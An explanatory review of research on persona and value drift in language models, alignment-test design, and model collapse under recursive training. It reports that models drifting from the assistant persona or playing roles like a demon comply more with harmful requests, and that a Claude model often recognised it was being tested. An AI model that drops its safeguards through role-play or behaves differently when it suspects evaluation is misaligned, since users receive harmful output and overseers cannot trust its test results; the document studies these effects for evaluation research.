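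Ipsative stability compares topics at the same length of conversation, so it doesn't show that Sauron has reversed his priorities since the start. A further analysis confirmed that the personas drifted towards a similar set of values. Kovač and colleagues suspect that instruction training causes this drift, because it mainly prepares models to be assistants.

Other researchers found the same kind of change at about the same time and called it *persona drift*. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. One proposed cause, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the model gives less weight to its original instruction as the conversation gets longer. Another is that models learn from human ratings to give people the responses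 they seem to expect.

When two models talk to each other, however, it's hard to separate the effect of a long conversation from the effect the models have on one another. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of earlier studies of drift in *Persistent Personas?*, and it applies to Kovač's experiment too. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a fixed list of user messages instead. Seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, in others.

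The models still moved out of character over the conversation, and did so more when the user asked for help. Their personality scores moved away from the character's and towards the scores the same models get without a role. Every conversation fit within the length of text the models can process, so the instruction to play the character was always available to them.

The default assistant can drift as well. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this drift in three open models using their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For each model, they recorded the average activations for hundreds of roles and for its normal behaviour as an assistant. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the assistant to get a direction, the "Assistant Axis". A response's position along this axis shows how assistant-like the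 model is at that moment.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their normal position when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss whether AI is self-aware. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next response, but only about 10% of the variation in its change from the previous response. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before.

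That could explain why drift goes in opposite directions in the two studies. A model playing a vampire drifts back towards its default when asked for a recipe, because that request suits an assistant, while a model playing an assistant drifts away from that default when pressed to describe its inner life.

When Lu and colleagues gave models a role and then a harmful request, models that had drifted further from the assistant persona complied more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 between distance and compliance. The role itself also mattered, as models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

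To limit the drift, the team set a minimum position on the axis, τ, and corrected the activations h whenever they fell below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis and ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. If τ is 10 and the position is 7, the minimum is −3, and the formula moves the activations three units back towards the assistant (taking v to have length 1). If the position is 12, nothing changes. In two of the models, this reduced harmful responses to prompts that use a role to get around safety training by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four standard benchmarks.

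Further training can also help a model stay in a role. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated civic meetings and compared models trained on particular speakers with models that were only given instructions. Scores on an automatic test of who was speaking changed less between early and late turns for the trained models (by 0.080 on average, compared with 0.128), although the trained models did better in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

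### What should a test of alignment look like?

Alignment tests are meant to show whether a model will act as its developers and users intend. Kovač and colleagues recommend that evaluators also ask the same questions in many contexts and report a model's stability alongside its size or knowledge.

The choice of contexts matters as much as their number. When the team extended the Tolkien experiment to 14 topics, stability was lower for topics with longer opening messages. A test of only coding conversations would have missed most of the drift that Lu and colleagues found. Evaluators should therefore include long conversations and emotional ones. They should also compare the model's answers with what it does when given a task, since even Mixtral's benevolence scores were a poor guide to its donations.

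Not every change is a fault, however. Suppose an evaluator asks an assistant whether it would report a safety defect. If the answer is yes after a chat about football but no after a chat about cooking, something is wrong. If the answer changes because the user has asked the assistant to play a ruthless executive, the change is useful in a business simulation but not when the assistant is handling real defect reports. Kovač and colleagues similarly say that simulating a population requires a model that changes its expressed values on instruction, but that an assistant may be safer from misuse if it doesn't. An evaluator therefore has to decide which changes are wanted before calculating a score.

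A model that plays Stalin with the same cruelty in every conversation is perfectly stable, so high stability doesn't mean good values. A model that refuses to express cruel values will make its villains resemble its heroes, which will lower its rank-order stability because there is little difference between the characters to preserve. Kovač and colleagues suspect that this happened in their study. Instruction training improved ipsative stability in every model family where they could compare versions, but had no such consistent effect on rank-order stability. The newer GPT-3.5 was also slightly less stable than the older one, which they attribute to additional alignment training. They did not test either explanation directly.

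Luz de Araujo and colleagues observed a related trade-off between staying in role and safety. At the start of a conversation, models with a persona were more willing to answer harmful requests than the same models without one. As the persona faded, they refused more of these requests.

The context of an alignment test almost inevitably includes the fact that it is a test. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and examined its internal states during an automated audit of its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts received a high score for awareness of being tested, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. A high score means the awareness appeared to be connected to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is available to all users,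 according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested affects its confidence in the model's safety, because it makes behaviour outside the tests harder to predict. But cheema points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Asking the same question after conversations about chess, jokes and grammar would not measure this effect if the model recognised all three as tests. Evaluators would also need conversations that the model takes for ordinary use, so that they could compare how it behaves when it does and doesn't suspect a test.

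## How does machine-written text change when models learn from it or pass it on?

Language models increasingly work on text that other models wrote. An assistant may summarise an article that another model drafted, and developers train new models on web pages that contain machine-written posts. In the last part of his research, Kovač studies how culture changes under these conditions. He uses "culture" broadly, as is common in the study of cultural evolution, to mean any information that individuals pass on socially instead of genetically, such as a belief, a skill or a practice.

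Kovač worked on two studies of this question, each using a different method. One used a *transmission chain*, in which copies of a trained model rewrite a text in turn. The model gets no further training, so only the text changes. The other used *recursive training*, in which each new model trains on text that earlier models wrote, so the models change too. Both studies measured properties of the text, such as its tone or quality, rather than the values expressed in questionnaire answers.

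Kovač's main collaborator was Jérémy Perez, whose doctoral project in the Flowers team, *Relier la théorie de l'évolution culturelle aux concepts et modèles de l'intelligence artificielle*, connects cultural evolution with AI. Perez led the transmission-chain study, with Kovač as second author, and the two contributed equally to the study of recursive training. Perez also led a 2024 paper, *Cultural Evolution in Populations of Large Language Models*, which Kovač did not co-author.

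### The telephone game

In the telephone game, players whisper a message along a line and then compare the result with the original. Psychologists have used the same design since the 1930s to study what happens to information as people pass it on. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, replaced the people with copies of a language model. The first copy receives an instruction and a text by a human. Each later copy receives the same instruction and the text from the copy before it:

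textᵢ₊₁ = LLM(task, textᵢ).

The team started from 20 texts, which were news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments. They gave the models one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, each ran five chains of 50 steps for every combination of text and instruction, making 1,800 chains in all.

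In one of the starting texts, a veteran angrily tells someone who mocked their service in Vietnam that they are not friends. After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times, it had become a fairly civil note ending a friendship. A chain of texts inspired by it ended with a short essay on empathy and authentic relationships, and a chain of continuations ended with a tribute to a dead friend.

In the study of cultural evolution, an *attractor* is a form that texts or ideas tend towards from many different starting points. To find attractors, the team fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the starting text:

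final value = I + s × initial value.

If another 50 steps had the same effect, and another 50 after that, the value would approach

l = I / (1 − s),

provided that s is between −1 and 1. This is the attractor's position, and its strength is 1 − s. Suppose that I is 0.3 and s is 0.4 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The position is then 0.5 and the strength 0.6. A gloomy text at −0.5 moves to 0.1 after one chain and 0.34 after a second, while a cheerful one at 0.9 falls to 0.66 and then 0.56.

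Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense, but the four properties behaved differently:

| Property | Measure | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Estimated probability that the text is rude or disrespectful | Fell quickly to almost 0; the strongest attractors |
| Positivity | Sentiment score from −1 to 1 | Changed little with rephrasing; the other two instructions had more positive attractors |
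| Difficulty | Roughly the years of schooling a reader needs | Similar after one step but very different after many |
| Length | Number of characters | Fell with GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, rose with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral |

Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. To test whether the freedom allowed by the instruction explained this, the team asked Llama-3-8B for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom led to stronger attractors for every property except length.

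The straight line can be misleading. With both Llama models, the positivity scores ended up in two groups, one high and one low, but the formula still gives a single position, which could lie between the groups, where there are few texts. A strength near 1 means only that the starting value no longer predicts the final one, which would also be true if the final values were widely scattered. Perez and colleagues did check their method by estimating the attractors from the first ten steps, and found by eye that the texts at step 50 had moved in the predicted direction.

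### What tests of a single reply miss

Most benchmarks score a model's first reply, and the human ratings used in training usually apply to single replies too. In the telephone game, however, texts often differed significantly between the first step and many steps later, especially when the instruction gave the model more freedom.

The ranking of models can also change. For one starting text, Mistral-7B produced a less toxic text than Llama-3-8B after one step, but after nine steps Llama-3-8B's text was much less toxic. A developer who tested only the first step would have chosen the wrong model for a long chain. This single example doesn't show how common such reversals are.

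Some failures also appear suddenly. In one chain, Mistral-7B repeatedly continued a text about making xiangqi (Chinese chess) accessible to disabled players. It added 12 hashtags at one step and 283 at the next, and by step 45 it was writing only hashtags with brief descriptions. The team removed such hashtags before its main analysis because they created extreme values.

Testing each model in its own chain may not be enough either. When Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B took turns in a chain, the attractor was often, but not always, between the attractors for the two models alone. The main experiment also did not cover networks in which many models and people exchange text with different instructions, as they do in real systems.

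### What does "model collapse" mean?

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for the damage that training models on earlier models' output can do, and their 2024 article in *Nature* made the term widely known. In their account, a model first loses the rare parts of the human data, and later models produce text that has little in common with that data.

Rare features of text can disappear by chance when one model trains on another's output. Suppose one post in 1,000 contains a dialect word, and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If the next model trains on 1,000 of its posts, the chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the word is gone, it can't come back unless someone adds human text.

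Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some require errors on human data to grow without limit, some count any increase in error, and others concern lost diversity, lost rare cases or newly invented content.

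One of their examples is an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The researchers who trained it described this increase as collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had not collapsed, because the error had stopped rising.

Researchers also disagree about which experiments are realistic. In many early studies, each model trained only on its predecessor's output, as if all earlier text no longer existed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead let human and machine-written text accumulate, and the error stayed bounded. Later mathematical work found that the error stays bounded even when the human share of the data shrinks towards zero. If each generation adds as much text as humans originally wrote, for example, the human share is a tenth after nine generations and keeps falling.

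Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic failure of future models is unlikely, but that models will lose some rare data. Schaeffer and Kazdan also worked on the accumulation studies, so their review is not independent. They calculate that with the public text available, developers could train trillions of models before total collapse became noticeable. But in the dialect example, a word expected to appear once still has about a 37% chance of being lost, whether the next model trains on 1,000 posts or a billion.

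The disagreement has continued in 2026. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. This can be true even if accumulation keeps errors bounded, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that in a network of models, one trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if that data comes from a model with stable sources of its own.

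Deterioration also isn't always steady. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own output for ten generations. Their measure of how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The theory of cultural evolution predicts this pattern, because repeated learning makes a language more regular, but the language eventually becomes less expressive if its learners don't need to communicate with it.

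Guo and colleagues sustained the structure by having another model pick the 70% of passages that conveyed information best. Keeping a random 70% did not work. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) similarly attribute successful training on synthetic data to how humans design the process rather than to models improving themselves.

### Does the choice of human text matter?

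Most earlier studies of recursive training used only one or a few human datasets and treated the outcome as a general effect. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) asked whether the outcome depends on the human text. They call any growing mismatch between generated and human text a *distribution shift*, and use "collapse" only for harmful shifts, such as a loss of quality or diversity.

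When a quarter of the new text is synthetic, their procedure works like this:

1. The team trains a base model, which has had no chatbot training, on 8,000 human posts.
2. This model writes 1,000 posts. The team puts them into a pool with 3,000 newly drawn human posts.
3. The team takes a fresh base model and trains it on 4,000 posts drawn at random from the pool.
4. The new model writes another 1,000 posts, which join the pool with another 3,000 human ones. The cycle continues for 20 generations in total.

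For each generation, the team randomly picks one of four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Old text stays in the pool and three-quarters of each addition is human-written, so this is a much milder test than training each model only on its predecessor's output.

The team used five datasets: general tweets, tweets by US senators, two collections of Reddit posts, and opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. With general tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when a sixteenth of the new text was synthetic. They fell more at an eighth and a quarter, and the losses levelled off at about a half. Over the generations, both quality and diversity fell with one Reddit collection, but they fell little with the other or with the senators' tweets.

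For Wikipedia, oddly, the biggest losses came at intermediate shares of synthetic text. Kovač and colleagues suspect that models learn more readily from synthetic text because it resembles what they would write anyway. If so, a model given an intermediate share might largely ignore the human text and learn from a small amount of synthetic text. A simple simulation with this bias reproduced the pattern, so the explanation is possible but not confirmed.

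To find out which properties matter, the team divided four of the datasets into 200 clusters each, leaving out the senators' tweets because there were too few. They ran each of the 800 clusters at two synthetic shares, an eighth and a quarter, for a total of 1,600 chains. Regression then estimated how each property of the human text was related to the losses when the other properties stayed the same:

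| Property of the human text | Meaning | Result across all chains |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | How much the wording varies between texts | More loss of quality and diversity |
| Semantic diversity | How much the meaning varies between texts | Less loss of quality; no clear link to loss of diversity |
| Quality | Score from 0 to 100 by Llama-3.3-70B | Less loss of both |
| Gaussianity | How closely a map of the texts' meanings resembles a single bell-shaped cluster | More loss of both |
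| Length | Average number of characters | More loss of quality |
| Positivity | Sentiment score from −1 to 1 | Less loss of quality |

A thousand posts that describe the same football match in different slang have high lexical but low semantic diversity. The results suggest that they would deteriorate more than a thousand plainly worded posts on different subjects, which have low lexical but high semantic diversity. Lexical diversity was the most consistent predictor, with a significant effect in 11 of 18 regressions.

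The team measured lexical diversity with self-BLEU, a score for how much each text's wording overlaps with the others. A high score normally means low diversity, and the team doesn't say in the paper whether they inverted it. The variable name "diversity_selfbleu" suggests that they did, but if they didn't, the main finding would be reversed.

The "quality" score also reflects a particular idea of quality, because a text needs a complex topic and advanced vocabulary to get the top score. In a check on short stories, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.52, similar to those of an established AI judge.

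The regressions show only associations, so the team also tested the effect of quality directly by splitting datasets into quality levels. Quality fell by a smaller share for the better tweets, but there was no strong difference between levels for Reddit posts.

### Do changes spread from one part of the internet to another?

A model usually learns from many sites at once, so poor text from one site might affect what the model writes for another. To test this, Kovač and colleagues combined clusters of text from Wikipedia, Twitter and Reddit into 200 mixed datasets. They trained each model on all three domains, then had it write separate texts for each domain.

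The team tested whether six properties of each domain's human text predicted the loss of quality or diversity in that domain and in the others. They found 21 significant links, 18 of the 36 possible within domains and 3 of the 72 possible between them. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce three or four significant results among 72, so the results show little sign that domains influence each other. Kovač and colleagues conclude that different parts of the internet may change in different ways, even when the same models train on all of them.

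This may not hold for the largest models. The study used only small ones, and it fine-tuned models that were already trained, whereas the debate about collapse is mostly about training from scratch. The texts were all in English, and no human rejected models that wrote badly. Real models also don't come in distinct generations, although a pilot with up to 20 models per generation had similar results.

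### Tweets by US senators

The last experiment was about political leaning. The team used Llama-3.3-70B to rate tweets that US senators posted in 2021 on a scale from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right). They divided the tweets into a left-wing and a right-wing set, mixed the sets in five proportions, from all left to all right, and ran the same kind of recursive training on each mixture.

Strong left-wing and right-wing leanings weakened. A moderate left-wing leaning grew stronger, and a moderate right-wing leaning became left-wing. Most tweets remained political, but neutral tweets gradually replaced the most extreme ones on both sides.

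An attractor slightly to the left of the centre would produce all three results. Suppose that it is at 44, and that recursive training moves the average halfway there:

| Average at the start | Average at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 | Left-wing leaning shrinks |
| 48 | 46 | Left-wing leaning grows |
| 54 | 49 | Right-wing leaning reverses |
| 80 | 62 | Right-wing leaning shrinks |

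These numbers are invented, but Kovač and colleagues suggest a similar combination of a tendency to write neutral tweets and a shift to the left. The shift was more pronounced when they left out the neutral tweets. All four base models showed a similar pattern when tested separately. But the same AI judge rated all the tweets, so the position of the centre depends on what that judge rates as neutral. The three patterns also come from only five mixtures.

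A later paper, *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (2026), studies a loop in which feedback influences what the next model learns. It finds that "preference bias" increases across three tasks while "disparate bias" decreases.

Kovač and colleagues therefore warn against drawing general conclusions from one dataset. A researcher who used only moderately left-wing tweets would report that recursive training amplifies political bias, while one who used only strongly partisan tweets would report a reduction.
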